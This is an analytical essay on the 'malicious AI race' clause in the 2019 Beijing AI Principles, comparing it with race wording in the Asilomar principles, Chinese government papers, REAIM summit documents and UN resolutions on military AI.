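# Avoiding a malicious AI race: what the phrase means in AI principles and whether it changes behaviour

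## The clause in the Beijing AI Principles

AI principles are short public documents in which a company, government, research institute or group of scientists sets out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. They are more like a professional code of conduct than a law, and no court enforces them. Some contain a race clause, a sentence that calls for avoiding a race in AI, usually because the drafters expect people in a hurry to take less care. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 call for worldwide cooperation "so as to avoid malicious AI race", which is one of the more oddly worded race clauses.

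The Beijing document has fifteen principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The race clause is in the governance principle titled "Harmony and Cooperation". The other four governance principles cover employment, revising rules as the technology changes, writing more detailed guidelines, and long-term planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field).

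### Who wrote it and who endorsed it

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led the release on 25 May 2019, according to the release note attached to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's English edition of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. BAAI describes itself as a non-profit research institute, established in November 2018, whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint in a German data-protection journal, dates the release to 28 May. This is probably a mistake, since Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) appeared on 26 May and reported a launch on Saturday, the 25th.

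A research institute, not the Chinese government, issued the Beijing principles, so it is a mistake to cite them as a promise by China. Zeng does have ties to government, and told TIME (2023) of being "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". A separate set of national governance principles followed on 17 June 2019, a little over three weeks after the Beijing principles.

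Accounts differ on whether Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, signed. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* lists all three as endorsers, and *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy around the world, counts them among the supporters. The release note lists Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance, but no individual companies. A report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, explains the difference, because it mentions the three companies only as members of "an AI industrial league" that joined in the launch.

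Most likely, an alliance to which the companies belonged endorsed the principles, and later summaries omitted the alliance. The companies could still have signed separately, since the list in the release note ends with "etc." But the note comes from a centre that Zeng directs, and its compilers are unlikely to have left out three famous companies if each had signed for itself.

A pledge is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. It works, if at all, through the reputation of whoever made it. A company that only belongs to an endorsing alliance has less reason to keep the pledge than one that signed in its own name, because much less of its reputation is at risk.

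### What the sentence contains

The principle calls for cooperation to build a "global and comprehensive AI governance ecosystem" that spans disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions. The purposes of this cooperation are to avoid a malicious AI race, to share experience of governing AI, and to cope jointly with AI's effects in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". The principle devotes only a few words to avoiding a race.

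"Optimizing Symbiosis" is a favourite term of the computer scientist Zeng. Zeng's 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, trace the idea to Confucian harmony and extend it to harmony among governments, among countries, and between people and AI. One slide adds the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" Harmony in this sense allows rival research programmes and concerns how the rivals treat each other.

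In the English text, the clause "Cooperation should be actively developed" does not specify who should develop it. None of the five governance principles names an actor, though principles elsewhere in the document do. "Be Responsible" places its duty on "researchers and developers of AI", and "Use Wisely and Properly" places its duty on users. The word "country" does not appear in any of the fifteen principles.

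The principles do not define a race either. In the English text, the adjective "malicious" suggests that the drafters objected to one kind of race and would tolerate others. Zeng's later writing is consistent with this reading. Zeng (2021), an essay on international cooperation, contrasts "virtuous competition" with "vicious competition". It says that shared technical challenges, symposiums and open-source software foster the virtuous kind, and it lists the vicious kind alongside misuse and abuse without defining it. The essay says that AI is not a zero-sum game, meaning that one country's gain need not be another's loss, and it reports, without expressing concern, the Chinese government's plan to make the country a premier centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its main complaint is that some countries are trying to isolate others and that exchange between scientists is suffering. The essay was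 published about twenty months after the principles and uses different words, so it is evidence of the lead drafter's general outlook rather than a commentary on the clause.

### The Chinese word behind "malicious"

The Chinese original might narrow down the meaning. Chinese has a stock phrase for cut-throat competition, *èxìng jìngzhēng*, commonly used of firms that ruin one another and their market. The adjective *èxìng* also describes a malignant tumour, and it refers to harmful effects rather than intent. A similar word, *èyì*, means malicious in the ordinary English sense of ill will, and a hasty translator could write "malicious" for either one. The noun also matters, because *jìngzhēng* is the everyday word for competition of any kind, while the usual Chinese term for an arms race uses *jìngsài*.

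BAAI once hosted the Chinese text on a site of its own, but searches no longer find it, and the remaining evidence is thin. *Beijing's AI Principles* (greentfrapp, 2019), a blogger's notes on the Chinese version, reports no significant difference from the English "except for some mistranslations", which it does not list. Its summary of "Harmony and Cooperation" mentions cooperation between fields and organisations but not a race. The two English editions differ slightly. One has "a community of common destiny" where the German reprint has "a human community with a shared future", both translations of the same Chinese political slogan. The words "malicious AI race" are the same in both editions.

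A later Chinese text that Zeng signed shows the risk of reading too much into a single word. In October 2023 more than twenty scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park in England, and some of them signed a joint statement on AI safety. The Chinese version published by Tsinghua AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University, uses *èyì* for bad actors and a third adjective, *lǔmǎng* (reckless), for the competition that governments should curb. Its noun for competition is the everyday *jìngzhēng*, even though the statement is about the dangers of frontier AI and the duties of the leading AI countries. Finding *jìngzhēng* in the 2019 original would therefore not prove that its drafters meant commercial competition. Until the original is found, arguments about their intentions should not rest on the English adjective.

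### Three kinds of race

American readers in particular were likely to think first of an **arms race**, a rivalry in which states build up military power in response to one another. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* describes "frequent analogies to an 'arms race'" in discussion of the two countries during Donald Trump's first presidency. Zeng's other work gives the military meaning some support, since the Paris Peace Forum biography lists Zeng as founding director of a Defense AI and Arms Control Network, among other bodies. The document itself gives it little support, since none of the fifteen principles mentions weapons, armed forces or war. The closest is a general rule against using AI to harm human beings. The drafters also had a precedent for mentioning an arms race explicitly, because the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which came out of a conference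 in California, already had a separate sentence on an arms race in autonomous weapons.

A **capability race** is a contest among companies or states to be first to build more capable AI, military or not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the idea that powerful countries serve their own interest by speeding up development to reach AGI before their competitors. It argues that racing greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed, while the winner may not gain the domination it hoped for. The risk of nuclear instability suggests that a capability race between states can gradually become an arms race.

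The usual worry about a capability race is that developers will cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind their rivals. Suppose a thorough safety test takes two months, so a developer that runs it releases its model two months after a rival that skips it. If each developer expects the other to skip the test, each has a reason to skip it too, even if neither is malicious and both would prefer that both ran it.

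The harm comes from expecting a race, so a false belief that one is on could have the same result as a true one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, argues that the race for the best AI, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely, along with cooperation and dialogue between research groups and companies. This is an argument about incentives, and the review does not measure how much safety work any developer has dropped.

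Several parts of the Beijing document are consistent with this concern. One principle is to work continuously on making AI systems robust and controllable, and another is to encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The Ditchley Park statement, which Zeng signed, also mentions reckless competition alongside the danger of uncontrolled frontier AI.

The third possibility is **destructive commercial rivalry**, in which companies or regions pour money into the same thing, undercut one another and wreck the market. Chinese officials do talk about AI in this way. On 29 August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning agency, told a press briefing that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach", in the translation Fortune carried. Nurmamat's *China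 doubles down on AI* gives the phrase as "disorderly competition and blind expansion". Zhang wanted each province to build on its own strengths and not duplicate the others' work. According to Fortune, the warning reflected a fear of repeating the overcapacity in electric vehicles, which had helped to push down prices across the economy.

Zhang was complaining about waste and did not ask anyone to slow down. The commission promised to keep issuing vouchers that subsidise companies' access to computing power, as Nurmamat reports, and the government's plan that week set targets of over 70 per cent adoption of AI-powered devices by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. At the same briefing, another official called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025).

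Commercial rivalry and a capability race can call for opposite responses. In 2024 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu slashed the prices of their large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Cheng (2024) reports in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* that executives of leading Chinese AI start-ups expected the price war to speed up the launch of more advanced models and help close the gap with American competitors. They spoke at the annual conference of BAAI, the institute that had released the race clause five years before. Someone worried about ruinous pricing would want to end the price war, while someone worried about a capability race would object to the faster progress that the executives welcomed.

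The August 2025 warning came from a different body six years later, so it cannot show what Zeng's team meant in 2019, but it shows that a Chinese official can naturally say "avoid bad competition in AI" while pressing for faster deployment. Judging by the surrounding principles, the clause seems to fit the capability race best, though not by much. One principle warns against monopolies of data and platforms, which suggests that the drafters were also thinking about market behaviour. They may have meant all of these things loosely at once.

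### Five questions to put to the clause

The uncertainty matters because the kind of race determines who would have to act and how. Any race clause is specific enough to act on when it answers five questions.

| Question | What an answer could look like | The Beijing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies that train models above a stated size | No actor |
| To what conduct? | Running a safety test before release | "Cooperation", with no rule on building or releasing AI |
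| From what threshold? | A stated amount of computing power, or a dangerous ability that a test has found | No line between a malicious race and ordinary competition |
| Who checks? | An outside inspector with access to the model | No one |
| What follows a breach? | A fine, or a public finding against the company | Nothing |

The clause comes closest to being specific about conduct, because it calls for cooperation, which is at least something people can do. But cooperation is very easy, since an institute can act on the clause by holding an international conference on AI governance while the companies in its industry alliance train new models as fast as their chips allow.

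In the drafters' defence, they seem to have known that the document was general, since its "Subdivision and Implementation" principle calls for more specific guidelines for particular fields and uses. Zeng told Xinhua at the launch that the principles reflected "our position, vision and our willingness to create a dialogue". A document meant to start a dialogue does not need to set a threshold or appoint an inspector. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* notes that the Chinese initiatives lacked enforcement and that guidelines elsewhere had the same weakness.

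TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), published within three weeks of the principles' release, was harsher. It allowed that the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found the result hard to take seriously given how China was using AI at the time. Its criticism concerned domestic policy and individual rights, and does not directly address the race clause. Its remark on Tencent is more useful here. A Tencent representative had set out the company's approach to AI a year earlier in much more specific terms, but the commentary held that even this lacked the detail a reasonable sceptic would need to believe it.

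The five questions test how detailed the clause is, not whether its endorsers were sincere. But outsiders can't judge sincerity without that detail. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the industry alliance all endorsed the clause in 2019, and it is worded too vaguely for anyone to show whether any of them has kept to it since.

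## Race language in other declarations, 2017 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains two race clauses, written two years before the Beijing clause and in plainer words. AI researchers drew up the 23 principles at a conference at Asilomar in California, organised by the institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." A lethal autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target without a person approving the attack.

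### What the two Asilomar principles forbid

Principle 5 forbids only cutting corners on safety, although its title suggests that it forbids racing. Two companies can both work as fast as they can to release a model first and still comply, as long as neither skimps on safety. Principle 18 forbids the race itself, even if everyone in it is careful.

*Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) explains in a footnote that principle 18 is specifically about lethal autonomous weapons, and that the risk of companies racing to create AI comes under principle 5. If an army tests its autonomous drones thoroughly and then buys ten thousand of them because a neighbour bought five thousand, it has kept to principle 5 but helped to start the arms race that principle 18 opposes. A chatbot company that skips a safety test to launch before a competitor has broken principle 5, and principle 18 doesn't apply.

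The Beijing clause uses a single phrase, "malicious AI race", for what the Asilomar principles cover separately in principles 5 and 18. Of the three, only principle 5 places a duty on anyone, namely "teams developing AI systems".

The institute ran a series of articles in which Ariel Conn asked researchers what they thought of each principle. Dan Weld, a professor at the University of Washington, hoped there would be no arms race in autonomous weapons, but complained that principle 18 "doesn't seem to have any operational form". He expected each side to deny racing, blame the other, and keep making its own weapons more accurate. Adding the words "states should" to principle 18 would not answer this objection, because each state could still deny that it was racing.

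Bart Selman of Cornell separated the question of whether an arms race "should" be avoided from whether it "can" be, and thought the second might be much harder to answer. He saw the principle's main value as getting countries to discuss the matter, as they had discussed atomic and biological weapons. Toby Walsh, who led a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, told Conn that the arms race was already happening. If Walsh was right, the principle should have asked states to stop or slow the race rather than avoid it.

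Principle 5 partly avoids Weld's objection, because an inspector could in theory establish whether a team has cut corners without looking at any rival. But the inspector would need access to the team's work and a safety standard to compare it with, and the principle does not name a standard. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Susan Craw, a professor of AI, who thought the principle would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy.

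*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, a critique on the University of Wisconsin's website, made a similar complaint about the whole list. It argued that without transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities reasonably. It welcomed principle 18 but pointed out that AI was becoming a tool of economic and political as well as military competition.

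Two of the people Conn quoted on principle 5 disagreed about why anyone cuts corners, which affects how much a principle could do. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners "an act of selfishness", which makes sense only for someone who expects an outsized share of the benefits. Elon Musk had said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. If Greene is right, a public principle might shame people into better conduct. On Musk's account, even decent companies cut corners, so shame would do little. The word "malicious" in the Beijing text fits Greene's explanation better than Musk's.

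### Chinese documents after May 2019

Later Chinese documents did not repeat the Beijing race clause. On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee published eight principles for "responsible" AI. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), a translation from a Stanford University project, does not mention a race. Its third principle opposes data and platform monopolies and encourages "open and orderly competition". The word "malicious" occurs once, describing harmful applications of AI.

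The committee therefore encouraged competition among AI developers, within rules, less than a month after the Beijing drafters had warned of a malicious race. The two positions are compatible if the drafters objected only to malicious races. Still, the committee did not adopt the Beijing clause on races, although its seventh principle, on open collaboration, largely overlaps with the Beijing principle on cooperation.

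A draft pledge for the AI industry appeared in the same month from the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a different body from the alliance that endorsed the Beijing principles. DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) uses the word "race" only as one of the grounds on which algorithms should not discriminate. But the draft is much more specific about conduct than the Beijing principles' race clause. Signatories would evaluate the security and potential risks of their systems, ensure that people could promptly take over a system, and hold ethical reviews. They would also accept "society's supervision", though the draft has no procedure for that.

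A company that kept this pledge would do much of the work that people expect companies to neglect in a race. It would have no guarantee that its competitors were doing the same, because each signatory takes on its duties separately, regardless of what its rivals do.

#### Arms race wording in two military papers

Chinese diplomats have used the words "arms race" in papers on military AI. In December 2021 China submitted a paper to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. According to China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), the paper was China's first proposal to regulate military applications of AI and aimed to prevent AI from becoming a new field of international arms race.

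China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is more cautious than the newspaper's account of it. It lists "prevent arms race" among the good results that regulation would bring, next to mutual trust and strategic stability. The requests to states come later and use other words. It asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently, "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", exercise self-restraint in research and development, and avoid using technologies prematurely where the consequences could be serious.

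"Absolute military advantage" is the closest any of these Chinese documents comes to a threshold, but it is so high that a state could seek a large advantage and still deny seeking an absolute one. The paper also allows countries to go on "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence, and almost every army describes its weapons as defensive. The wording probably suits a country that believes it is behind, because a rule against absolute advantage restrains the leader first. The rule isn't necessarily bad for that reason, but other governments have a reason to read it as a bargaining position.

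By 2025, preventing an arms race had gone from a hoped-for result to a request. When the UN General Assembly asked its members for their views on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which calls for efforts to avoid miscalculation and "prevent an arms race in this field". This is a race clause in the full sense and, unlike the Beijing clause, it comes from a government. The reply repeats the 2021 wording on absolute advantage and adds that states should not use AI to undermine "the legitimate security interests of others". It does not define an arms race or propose a way to detect one.

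#### General AI documents without a race clause

China's best-known general statement on AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 20 October 2023, contains no race clause. It calls on all countries, especially major ones, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. On civilian AI, it asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use the technology, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development.

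The Chinese text of the initiative is relevant to what "malicious" means in the Beijing principles. China (2025), a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, prints the initiative in both languages. The Chinese version uses the adverb *èyì*, "maliciously", twice, once for obstructing other countries' AI development and once for cutting off the global AI supply chain. The English version omits it both times. In this government document, "maliciously" therefore describes holding another country back, not developing AI too fast. Zeng Yi made a similar complaint in the 2021 essay, that some countries were trying to isolate others. This doesn't establish what the Beijing drafters meant in 2019, but it is a second reason, after the missing Chinese original, not to rely heavily on the English adjective.

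The same submission reprints three later texts: the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, a plan of September 2024 to help developing countries build up AI, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025. None of them mentions a race, and the Action Plan does not use the word "competition" either. Its thirteen points are mostly about doing more, sooner. They include calls to build data centres, computing power and clean electricity faster, and to encourage "bold experimentation". One point calls for a risk testing system and shared emergency response arrangements. Another calls for companies from different countries to cooperate on safety in specific fields, roughly as Asilomar principle 5 does for teams, but it does not mention cutting corners.

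In the Action Plan's passage on open-source software, China asks everyone to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste". This recalls the third meaning of a bad race, destructive commercial rivalry. A month later, an official of China's planning agency made nearly the same complaint about the country's provinces.

Of eight Chinese documents issued between June 2019 and July 2025, only the two military papers mention a race, and both mean an arms race. The other six are the two documents from June 2019, the 2023 initiative and the three later texts. None of the eight has a sentence against a capability race.

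### "Winning the Race"

Three days before China's Action Plan appeared, the White House published its own, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes President Trump's description of the prize as "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The American title implies that a race is under way and that the goal is to win it, whereas the Asilomar, Beijing and Chinese diplomatic texts present a race as a danger.

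The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the "race" in the diplomatic texts is a build-up of weapons, while dominance in AI generally would be the prize of a capability race. A government can consistently oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons and want its companies to build the best models first. In practice it would be hard to keep the two apart, since an army can use many of the abilities those companies are trying to build, and "global dominance" sounds to a rival much like the "absolute military advantage" that the Chinese papers oppose.

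Although the Chinese plan lacks race language, almost every point in it calls for faster construction and wider use of AI. The plan differs from the American title mainly in who should benefit. It calls for open-source sharing and help for developing countries, whereas dominance is by definition for one country. That difference matters for trust between states, but it would not slow the development of more capable AI, and open sharing might well speed it up.

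### Arms race wording in international texts on military AI

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes in its yearbook that governments used to discuss military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, but have paid more attention to military AI as a whole since 2023. A main venue has been a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a document that states, companies and others are invited to join. The words "arms race" appear in the second document but not in the first or third.

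The first, REAIM (2023), came out of a summit in The Hague. It mentions concern about "unintended escalation" and contains what may be the clearest short description of the racer's dilemma in any of these texts. In one sentence of its eighth paragraph, it recognises that an army that is slow to adopt AI may find itself at "a military disadvantage", and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. The first risk gives armies a reason to hurry, which makes the second more likely. REAIM then calls for an exchange of lessons about reducing risk, but leaves each army to judge how quickly to adopt AI.

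The second document, REAIM (2024), came from Seoul and lists "risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and lowering threshold of conflict". It asks states to recognise the risk but not to avoid the race, so this is a mention of a race rather than a race clause. A later paragraph stresses that work on responsible military AI can go on in parallel with research and innovation and should not "hamper" them. That paragraph protects military research and innovation, which also feed an arms race.

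The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its *Pathways to Action* is the most practical of the three. REAIM there names miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation as risks, and omits an arms race. In its place come measures that a defence ministry could actually carry out:

- legal reviews of new weapons
- records that let an investigator trace what a system did
- a designated official in each department
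- voluntary exchanges of information about national policies
- visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security"
- arrangements for talking to one another in a crisis

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, criticised the outcome document for drawing less support than those of the first two summits and for leaving out three of the five core recommendations of the process's own expert commission. It also doubted whether there would be a fourth summit.

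At the Hague summit, the United States launched a separate document, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not legally binding (Lieber Institute, 2023). It opens by observing that "an increasing number of States are developing military AI capabilities" and moves directly to how they should use them (U.S. Department of State, 2023). A summary of the November 2023 version in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, covers legal compliance, oversight, testing, safeguards and staff training (AGORA, 2023). These measures all concern the quality of each state's systems, so an army could follow them fully without limiting how many systems it builds or how fast it builds them.

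#### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), adopted in December as resolution 79/239, lists "the risk of an arms race" in its preamble, along with miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. The preamble sets out the Assembly's concerns. The numbered paragraphs, which contain what it decides or requests, do not mention a race. They affirm that international law applies, encourage states to study the matter and hold discussions, and ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

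The list in the preamble is almost the same as the one the Seoul summit adopted three months earlier. A 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria introduced has another version. In the passage that the campaign Stop Killer Robots quotes, the list begins with "the risk of an emerging arms race" and continues with miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Drafters seem to be copying a stock formula from text to text. That makes it easier for many governments to accept, but it also means each new appearance of the phrase is weak evidence that anyone thought about it afresh.

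UN discussion of military AI has led mostly to further discussion. The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025), summarises the states' replies and lists proposals for norms. According to the United Nations, the follow-up resolution, 80/58, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva where states could discuss that report. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the exchanges took place over three days in June 2026 and were the first such gathering under UN auspices. The American delegation had objected even to this step, warning that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" (quoted by the Arms Control Association).

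#### A gap between military and civilian texts

Resolution 79/239 specifies in its preamble that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". This limit matters more for a race clause than the resolution's mild verbs do. The most recent UN text on AI governance in general is a Russian draft resolution, which a committee of the General Assembly adopted in November 2026 and the full Assembly is due to consider in December. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that this draft has the opposite limit, leaving out military uses of AI.

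The UN normally divides work this way, with separate committees for disarmament and economic questions. But AI, as REAIM acknowledged in The Hague, develops "primarily in the civil domain". If a company trains a more capable model because it fears a rival, and then sells the model to an army, resolution 79/239 covers the military use but not the training. By the time the resolution applies, the company has already decided how much safety testing to do.

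REAIM's A Coruña document comes closest to bridging this gap. In a paragraph on testing methods, it advises states to anticipate "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", and mentions AGI and superintelligence. Assurance here means showing that a system is reliable and secure. This resembles the usual worry about a capability race, that AI systems improve faster than people's ability to check them. But the paragraph treats the speed as outside states' control and does not ask anyone to reduce it.

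### The five questions put to ten texts

The five questions asked about the Beijing clause also apply to documents without a race clause, because a duty to test a system could reduce corner-cutting without mentioning it.

| Text | Race wording | Whom does it bind? | To what conduct? | From what threshold? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principle 5, 2017 | Race clause, against corner-cutting | Teams developing AI | Cooperating on safety standards | Unnamed standards | No one | Nothing |
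| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principle 18, 2017 | Race clause, against an arms race | No actor | Avoiding the race | None, within lethal autonomous weapons | No one | Nothing |
| Governance principles in DigiChina's translation, June 2019 | None | Developers, users and other interested parties | "Open and orderly competition", safety assessment | None | An accountability mechanism, still to come | Nothing |
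| Draft industry pledge in DigiChina's translation, June 2019 | None | Signatory companies and institutes | Assessing risks, letting people take over a system | None | Society, with no procedure | Nothing |
| Military papers of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021 and 2025 | A hoped-for result in 2021, a race clause in 2025 | Countries, especially major ones | Not seeking "absolute military advantage" | "Absolute", undefined | No one | Nothing |
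| Initiative of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023 | None | All countries, especially major ones | A "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI | None | A testing system, still to come | Nothing |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Lists an arms race as a risk | States and others that join | Obeying international law, keeping people responsible | None | Each state for itself | Nothing |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 79/239, 2024 | Lists an arms race as a risk, in the preamble | UN member states | Studying and discussing military AI | None, within military AI | No one | Nothing |
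| Action Plan reprinted by China, 2025 | None | "All parties" | Faster building, sharing, safety testing | None | A testing system, still to come | Nothing |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | None | States, industry and others | Testing, legal reviews, exchanging information | None | Each state for itself, with voluntary visits | Nothing |

Nine of the ten entries name an actor, unlike the Beijing clause, but "all parties" and "all countries" are so broad that no one in particular has to act first. The texts set almost no thresholds. Two apply only to a particular field, and the Chinese military papers use the word "absolute", but none gives a number or a test result above which a duty begins. No text attaches a consequence to a breach. A declaration that is not a treaty could hardly impose a fine, though it could provide for a public finding that a party had broken its word.

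The draft Chinese industry pledge and the A Coruña text have the most specific lists of conduct, and neither mentions a race. Weld's objection to principle 18 may explain why. A race happens between parties, so drafters who want to give one party a task have to replace it with something that party can do alone, such as testing a system before using it.

Replacing a race clause with a duty to test leaves out what rivals do to each other, which even a vague race clause addresses. A developer that expects its competitor to skip a two-month test has the same reason to skip it, even if both have signed a document in favour of testing. Information about the competitor could change its mind, but of the ten texts only the one from A Coruña does much to provide it, through voluntary exchanges and visits. Those are for states and their armed forces, and nothing comparable in these texts would let one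 AI company see whether another had run its tests.

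## Four views of a promise not to race

People who agree that most race clauses set no standard and provide for no inspector may still disagree about whether to write them. Defenders see a vague promise as a start that later rules can build on, while critics see it as an empty gesture or a tactic. Much of the present US government and the heads of some leading AI companies think the race is real and that the responsible course is to win it. Their opponents answer that the race is avoidable, or that it would end badly even for the winner.

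### The promise is worth making

A declaration that no court enforces can still change what people expect of one another. International lawyers call such texts soft law. Governments often accept wording in a statement of intent that they would refuse in a treaty. Critics can then quote it back at them, officials have a reason to meet, and negotiators of a later treaty have an agreed text to build on. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 as a non-binding resolution, and in 1966 adopted two treaties that turned most of it into law.

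TechNode harshly criticised the substance of the Beijing principles but defended their publication on similar grounds. Chinese companies had mostly discussed AI ethics in Chinese, for a domestic audience, so an English text from China gave foreigners something to respond to. The commentary compared AI to carbon emissions, where a norm means little unless China accepts it. TechNode also thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which backs BAAI, had "very likely" approved the text, and it called the principles a step towards an official position. That was a guess, but soft law should work this way, with a research institute trying out wording that a government later adopts.

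Chinese academics now put more weight on contact between governments than on principles. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, argues in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) that the question of who is winning is "increasingly incomplete". Xiao says no country can deal alone with cyberattacks, biological misuse, military instability or the loss of control over AI, so China and the United States should discuss safety standards, ways to evaluate risks, and crisis communication "even amid strategic competition". A text from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre, likewise calls for putting AI safety on the agenda whenever senior officials of the two countries meet.

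Neither text calls for slowing down. Xiao approvingly quotes President Xi Jinping's hope, from a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Someone who holds that view could sincerely sign a clause against corner-cutting, like Asilomar principle 5, but a clause against a capability race would be much harder to reconcile with it.

Support for dialogue also comes from outside China. The Star's *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI* prints part of a speech that Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, gave at a forum during the same Shanghai conference. Lessig argues that governments and scientists should work together because "we do not know how to control advanced AI" and are racing to build it anyway. On this view, a shared statement of the danger is useful even without a remedy, because no country has one yet.

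A declaration can also have effects through its drafters' careers. Zeng Yi was the lead drafter of a clause against "malicious" racing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, names him among the leaders of CnAISDA, the AI safety institute that China set up in June 2025. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng, prompted by an open letter that called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. The headline was "Better slow than sorry". An editor probably chose it, but if it reflects Zeng's view, he now objects to speed as well as "malicious" racing, and from a position closer to policy.

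The best reply to the soft-law argument is that soft law needs time and later texts that build on it, and so far the Beijing clause has had neither. Eighteen years passed between the Universal Declaration and the two treaties, which is too long for anyone who expects AGI within a decade. Later official Chinese documents on civilian AI did not adopt the Beijing wording on races.

Defenders can answer that the contacts matter more than the wording. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which, as MIRI quotes it, calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Texts like the Beijing principles may have made that easier, but this would be very hard to show, since both governments had other reasons to attend the summit.

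### The promise is empty, or a tactic

By the time the Beijing principles appeared, some people were already tired of such lists. TechNode's timeline of AI ethics statements, speeches and new institutes has a dozen entries between October 2017 and May 2019. The commentary quotes Chris Byrd, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: "We've got enough [AI principles]. We need to start getting into the details." It calls for technical accounts of how to build systems that follow the listed values, and says none of the lists includes any. It still ranks the Beijing text above the principles released a few days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because the OECD's were blander and the Beijing text at least acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

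A promise with undefined terms doesn't require its signers to give anything up. Tsinghua University gave up no research project by endorsing the race clause, and it would have given up none if the wording had been much sterner. Game theorists call such a message "cheap talk", meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it and no one is bound by it. An outsider learns little from it, because an institution that intended to race as hard as it could would have signed just as readily.

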